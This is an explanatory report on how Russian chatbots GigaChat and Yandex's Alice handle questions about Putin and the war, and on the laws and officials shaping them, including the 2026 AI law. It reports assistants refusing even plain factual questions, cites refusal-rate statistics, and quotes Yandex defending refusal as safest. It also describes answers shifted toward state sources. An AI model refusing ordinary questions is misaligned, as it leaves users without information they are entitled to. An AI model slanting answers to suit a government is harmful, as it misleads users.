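Journalists at The Bell, one of the outlets on GigaChat's list, tried a similar question and got similar recommendations. A day after publishing this, they reported that GigaChat had switched to recommending state-controlled news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and no longer described its suggestions as independent.

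Chatbots' replies vary, so a few screenshots could exaggerate such a change, but a switch from banned outlets to state agencies within a day of bad publicity is very unlikely to be chance. Sber could hardly have retrained the whole model that fast, so it probably changed a hidden instruction, a filter or the list of sources that GigaChat consulted. Users who asked what to read still got an answer instead of a canned refusal, but the answer now suited the state.

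### Why both avoid questions about Putin

Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that GigaChat and Alice AI were still refusing even innocent questions about Putin in late 2026. The article introduces an interview with Anna Ryzhova, who studies how language models are adapted to Russian propaganda at the University of Passau in Germany. She discusses, among other questions, whether Putin is a good leader. Many chatbots avoid personally judging a living politician, but they can still summarise what his supporters and critics say.

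Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, came close to explaining the company's caution at a forum in 2024, when he said that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now", as The Moscow Times reported. He added that if Yandex had answered badly, the authorities would most likely have banned its system altogether. This is the best direct evidence of a motive, and it suggests that Yandex cared less about promoting a view of Putin than about avoiding an answer that could get its system banned. That gives the company good reason to block even harmless questions about him, because if it answers some of them, it will sooner or later give a bad answer.

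Sber has said that its model will fit "traditional values", and Russia's 2026 AI law uses similar language. This commitment goes further than Kraynov's wish to avoid trouble, because a model can't express values by refusing to answer. But it leaves unclear how GigaChat should respond to questions about Putin.

### Western chatbots that also refuse

Chatbots from non-Russian companies also sometimes refuse to discuss politicians. In the Ghent study, Google's Gemini with its default safety filters declined 8.0% of requests about US-born figures and 1.0% of requests about Russian-born ones. Nearly all of the refusals about Americans were error messages, so they came from a guardrail. Noels and colleagues also had answers from Gemini with most of the filters switched off, and in that set it declined 0.7% of requests about US-born figures. The two sets came from different versions of Gemini, so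 the filters may not account for the whole difference.

GigaChat and YandexGPT stand out for how often they refuse requests about politicians from any country. The gap between their refusal rates for domestic and foreign politicians was proportionally smaller than Gemini's or DeepSeek's. They refused requests about Russians a little over twice as often as requests about Americans. Gemini refused requests about US-born politicians eight times as often as requests about Russian-born ones, and DeepSeek refused requests about Chinese-born politicians seven times as often as requests about Americans.

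Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, is an even closer parallel to YandexGPT. *The silence of the LLMs* (2025), by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, compared Bard with ChatGPT and Bing Chat in several languages and found that Bard often declined questions about Putin asked in Russian. Since an American company's chatbot also did this, a refusal to discuss Putin in Russian is by itself weak evidence of pressure from the Kremlin. Google may have worried about false statements in a language where its model was less reliable, or about politics in general.

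The case for political pressure is much stronger for Yandex than for Sber, because Kraynov described the threat of a ban himself. For Sber, it rests mainly on the fact that GigaChat began recommending state news agencies in August 2025. Sber might have blocked the question out of caution about errors, but that doesn't explain why it chose state agencies as the replacement.

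## What do Russian law and officials demand of Alice?

Russian law makes some answers about the war or Putin dangerous for Yandex and its staff, though it does not prescribe what Alice must say. Officials have also attacked the company because Alice refused to answer. In July 2026, Putin signed an AI law that adds a check for "traditional values", but only for models whose developers seek a special status.

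### Which laws make an answer risky

Most of these laws are older than YandexGPT, and parliament wrote them to regulate websites, news outlets and people. *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users*, a 2022 investigation by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, traces the blocking system to 2012. That year parliament let state agencies blacklist websites they considered harmful to minors, and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, could block those sites without a court order. A 2013 law extended such blocking to "extremist" content and calls for unauthorised protests.

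On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion began, Putin signed laws that created two offences for speech about the war: spreading "false information" about the armed forces and "discrediting" them.

| Rules | Date | Main penalties | Do they reach a chatbot's operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of banned content | 2012 and 2013 | Blocking without a court order | Yes, as the owner of an online service |
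| News aggregators | In force since 2017 | Liability for inaccurate news, except from state-registered media | Only by analogy, unless the chatbot counts as a news service |
| "False information" about the armed forces | March 2022 | Up to 15 years in prison | Staff, but not the company |
| "Discrediting" the armed forces | March 2022 | Fine for a company, normally up to 500,000 roubles; prison for a person who repeats the offence | Yes, in principle |
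| Extremism | 2002, with later additions | Fines for distributing banned material; prison for public calls to extremism | Yes, if an answer reproduces banned material |
| "Foreign agents" | 2012, broadened in 2022 | Restrictions on those listed; media must label them | The labelling duty only by analogy, but the state can list a company |

The offence of spreading false information requires someone to have knowingly made false information public. Russian criminal law punishes only individuals, so a prosecutor would have to pursue a manager or developer and show that they knew what Alice would say. That is hard to prove for a sentence a model composed for one user. It would be easier if someone had complained and Yandex had left the answer unchanged. An accurate answer would offer little protection because the offence covers anything the government considers fake, as DFRLab notes.

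The law on "discrediting" is simpler to apply to Yandex itself, but a fine of 500,000 roubles was only about $6,000 at the exchange rate of November 2026, and a ban would hurt the company far more. A chatbot may repeat an offending claim to the next user in different words, so the claim can't simply be deleted like a newspaper article. A regulator who wanted to be sure of stopping it would have to block the whole service.

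A Moscow court declared Navalny's organisations extremist in 2021. Under the extremism rules, a favourable answer about them is therefore riskier than one about an ordinary critic of the government.

Press coverage of the 2024 dispute over Alice's silence and law firms' commentaries on the 2026 AI law mention no case against anyone over a chatbot's answer, though a minor case could have gone unnoticed. It is unclear how a Russian court would treat a sentence generated by a chatbot.

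### How Yandex's search handled the war in 2022

Yandex had to deal with these laws in its search engine before it had a large language model. On 16 and 17 March 2022, DFRLab ran searches on Yandex that appeared to come from Russia and compared the results with Google's. For "war in Ukraine", Yandex warned that some links were missing because of Russian legislation. The BBC, Meduza and Radio Free Europe were unavailable.

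The top ten news results for "Ukraine" all came from Russian media with a pro-Russian slant, and two repeated the false story about American biolabs. For "protests", only one of the top ten appeared to report factually on the anti-war protests in Russia, while every link on Google's first page was about those protests and the arrests.

Blocking explains why some sites are missing, and DFRLab attributes the order of the rest largely to the law on news aggregators, which makes it safer to show state-registered media than other sources. Yandex dropped blogs and foreign media from its aggregator and gave priority to approved outlets. Yandex could protect itself by preferring safer sources, so officials did not need to choose the headlines. Alice's web searches could introduce the same slant into its answers.

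DFRLab also found no pictures on Yandex of Marina Ovsyannikova, who had interrupted the state television news with an anti-war sign, even when it searched from an American IP address. It took this as a sign of censorship outside Russia too. But Yandex's image search may have been slow to add new pictures. DFRLab published its findings little more than two weeks after her protest, and none of the first fifteen pictures for "Ukraine" dated from 2022.

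Later in 2022, Yandex sold its news service to VK, another Russian internet company, but kept its search engine. In January 2025, YandexGPT declined to say who had started the war and referred the user to that search engine. The law requires Yandex to leave blocked sites out of its search results, so anyone who followed the suggestion would have had trouble finding the independent Russian press there.

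### The sale to Russian investors

Yandex's Dutch parent announced in February 2024 that it would sell most of its Russian business to a group of Russian investors. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* dates the change of ownership to May, but the sale closed in July. Co-founder Arkady Volozh, who has lived in Israel since 2015, and his management team had controlled the company through trusts. Half of the new investors had ties to major oil and gas companies.

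The sale made it easier for the Russian state to put pressure on Yandex's owners, but it cannot explain why Alice began to avoid politics, because Alice had stopped answering questions about Putin in August 2018, almost six years earlier. Alice's answers endorsing the Kremlin's account of the war in the Policy Genome audit came after the sale. However, several new models were also introduced after the sale, and there is no direct evidence that the new owners asked for those answers.

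### The dispute of May 2024

Within days of the change of ownership, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, complained that Yandex's chatbot had dodged his questions. He had asked when the United States passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist who collaborated with the Nazis. By his account, the chatbot replied that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. It told him that Kyiv was 429 kilometres from Belgorod, a Russian city near the border, but would not answer when he asked again.

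Questions about the date of a law, the site of a monument and the distance between two cities have factual answers, so a filter that blocks them is probably reacting to words associated with the war and not to any opinion in the answer. A simple list of banned words doesn't fully explain the Belgorod exchange, since the same question got through once, but Medvedev's post is the only record of that exchange.

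*As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) explains that Alice's silence about Bandera was politically awkward because Russian propaganda portrays Ukraine as a country full of Nazis and uses the monuments as evidence. By not discussing them, Alice failed to support the official story.

The Moscow Times reported that Medvedev called the chatbot a "terrible coward" and said its failures gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as foreign agents. The authorities can give people and organisations this label for criticising the Kremlin or the war. The Bell notes that the restrictions on foreign agents include a ban on publishing advertising, one of Yandex's main sources of income. Medvedev was objecting to Alice's silence, so he did not need to show that it had said anything illegal.

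Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, raised a similar complaint at a forum in Saint Petersburg later that month. Alice and Marusya, VK's voice assistant, would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*. Fadeyev had expected hard propaganda from ChatGPT and was surprised that it gave both sides' opinions. He asked why Russia's own tools hesitated to answer, and said the issue was the nation's attitude to its history, not censorship.

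Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected that companies were marketing the assistants as companions for children, and said a child should get one answer. As an example of what not to tell a child, he described an answer about the Bucha massacre in which one source blames the Russians and another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. Fadeyev had just praised ChatGPT for answering in roughly this way, so Yandex could not have satisfied both men by copying ChatGPT.

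Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, defended declining to answer as the safest choice for now. He said mistakes were tolerable on some topics but could lead to criminal prosecution on others. Medvedev's attack was unpleasant, but declining to answer broke no law.

An answer that lays out both sides may still break the law, because one of the sides may be what the law calls false information. Repeating the official version is the only way to avoid both the legal danger and the political complaints. That may be why Alice's answers in Russian had moved so close to the Kremlin's account by the time of the audit published in January 2026, though there is no evidence that anyone at Yandex ordered this.

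### What the 2026 AI law requires

The government sent its draft law on AI to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June 2026. The Duma passed it on 8 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July. The law has only 13 articles and leaves much of the detail to the government.

The draft law covers large foundation models, which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that can do many different tasks at a human level or above and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. Meeting this definition has few consequences by itself, since the main requirements concern two categories, sovereign models and national models.

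| | Sovereign model | National model | Model without either status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company under Russian control | Russian company under Russian control | No such restriction |
| Foreign components | No | Yes, under an open licence | Yes |
| Ability to repeat the whole development process, including training | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Required | Required | Not required by this law |
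| Confirmation that the model fits Russian law and traditional values | Required | Required | Not required |

The law therefore does not require a values check for every chatbot. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that an earlier version would have regulated the whole AI market, but the adopted text places its specific duties on developers of sovereign and national models. These developers must secure their models, set rules for their operation and keep technical documentation. Providers of any large model must tell users who owns the rights to its output, a duty unrelated to politics. Yandex could keep running Alice on a model without sovereign or national status, but the existing war censorship laws would still apply.

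The status entitles developers to state support, which may include money, property and loan guarantees. The law also gives them access to state data for training, according to *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

The most valuable benefit could be a protected market. The government may decide where organisations can use only sovereign or national models, though in finance it needs the central bank's agreement. The explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be longer. If it were long enough, Yandex would need the status for commercial reasons, even though it is voluntary.

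The main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. Systems that already use other large models can keep them until 1 September 2032, as long as they store and process the data in Russia. The law creates no new offences or penalties. A developer whose model fails the values check would presumably not receive the status, and would face punishment only if it had broken another law.

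Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the Russian software company InfoWatch, objected that the law gives the government too much power and will entrench Sber and Yandex as a duopoly, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). If she is right, the law favors the two companies most likely to accept the check and makes it harder for less compliant rivals to compete.

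### What "traditional values" could mean for an answer

A presidential decree of November 2022 lists Russia's "traditional spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, strong families, mercy, justice, service to the Fatherland and historical memory. The list doesn't settle what a model should say about Bucha or Stalin. An official could argue that historical memory requires a frank account of Stalin's terror, or that patriotism requires a kinder one. How a model is judged therefore depends largely on the test questions and on who marks the answers.

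The law leaves that procedure to the government. On 9 October 2026, Tatyana Matveeva, a senior official in Putin's administration, said the detailed rules, including those on cultural and spiritual values, were still being prepared, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that in early November the administration again spoke of checking sovereign models against traditional values.

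The rules will also have to account for the difference between a model and an assistant. The status belongs to a model, but Alice's answers also depend on hidden instructions, web search and guardrails. Examiners who checked only the model would miss Alice's canned refusals. They could also reject a model for describing Bucha accurately, even if a guardrail would have kept every such answer from users in Russia. If the examiners test the finished assistant instead, Yandex might pass simply by having Alice refuse to answer, unless refusals count as failures.

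### Alice AI Foundation LLM

Yandex announced Alice AI Foundation LLM on 21 September 2026, two months after Putin signed the law. The Russian state broadcaster RT, relying on the business daily Vedomosti, reports in *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026) that Yandex trained the model from scratch without foreign components. The model has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens.

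RT calls the model sovereign, but the rules for that status don't take effect until March 2027, so the word can only describe how Yandex built it. The earlier Alice AI LLM started from Alibaba's Qwen, so it could not qualify as sovereign. It might qualify as a national model, a category that allows foreign components with an open licence. Both categories require Russian control, so the 2024 sale helps Yandex, which would have had difficulty meeting that condition under its Dutch parent.

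We cannot yet learn much about Alice's political answers from the new model. Yandex plans to use it as the basis for a future reasoning model and for Alice AI's ability to carry out tasks. Training from scratch removes Alibaba's influence and makes Yandex fully responsible for choosing the training texts. Yandex also published the model's weights, so outsiders can question it without Alice's filters. If the model describes the war accurately and Alice does not, something Yandex added later must be the cause.

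### Officials' demands since November 2026

Officials have recently talked less about Alice's silence and more about the values models pass on to users. On 20 November, Alexander Zhuravsky, the deputy head of a department in Putin's administration, called for models oriented towards traditional values, according to Vedomosti's *В АП призвали развивать ИИ-модели с традиционными ценностями* (2026).

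Six days later, Putin told Sber's annual AI conference that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing and shapes their minds. Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) reports that he asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers could train models in Russian values. He also said Russia itself must control how sovereign models behave. In 2023 he had similarly complained that Western models "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture".

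Boris Rapoport, another Kremlin official, was blunter. According to Meduza, he told a congress of political consultants on 2 December that the state needed to quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. His statement of intent places no legal duty on Yandex, but it suggests that the Kremlin does not think Russian models reflect its ideology well enough yet.

Rapoport estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. The values check does not affect those models unless the government restricts their use. Yandex could also lose users to them, because people who get no answer from Alice can ask ChatGPT, as Fadeyev did in 2024.
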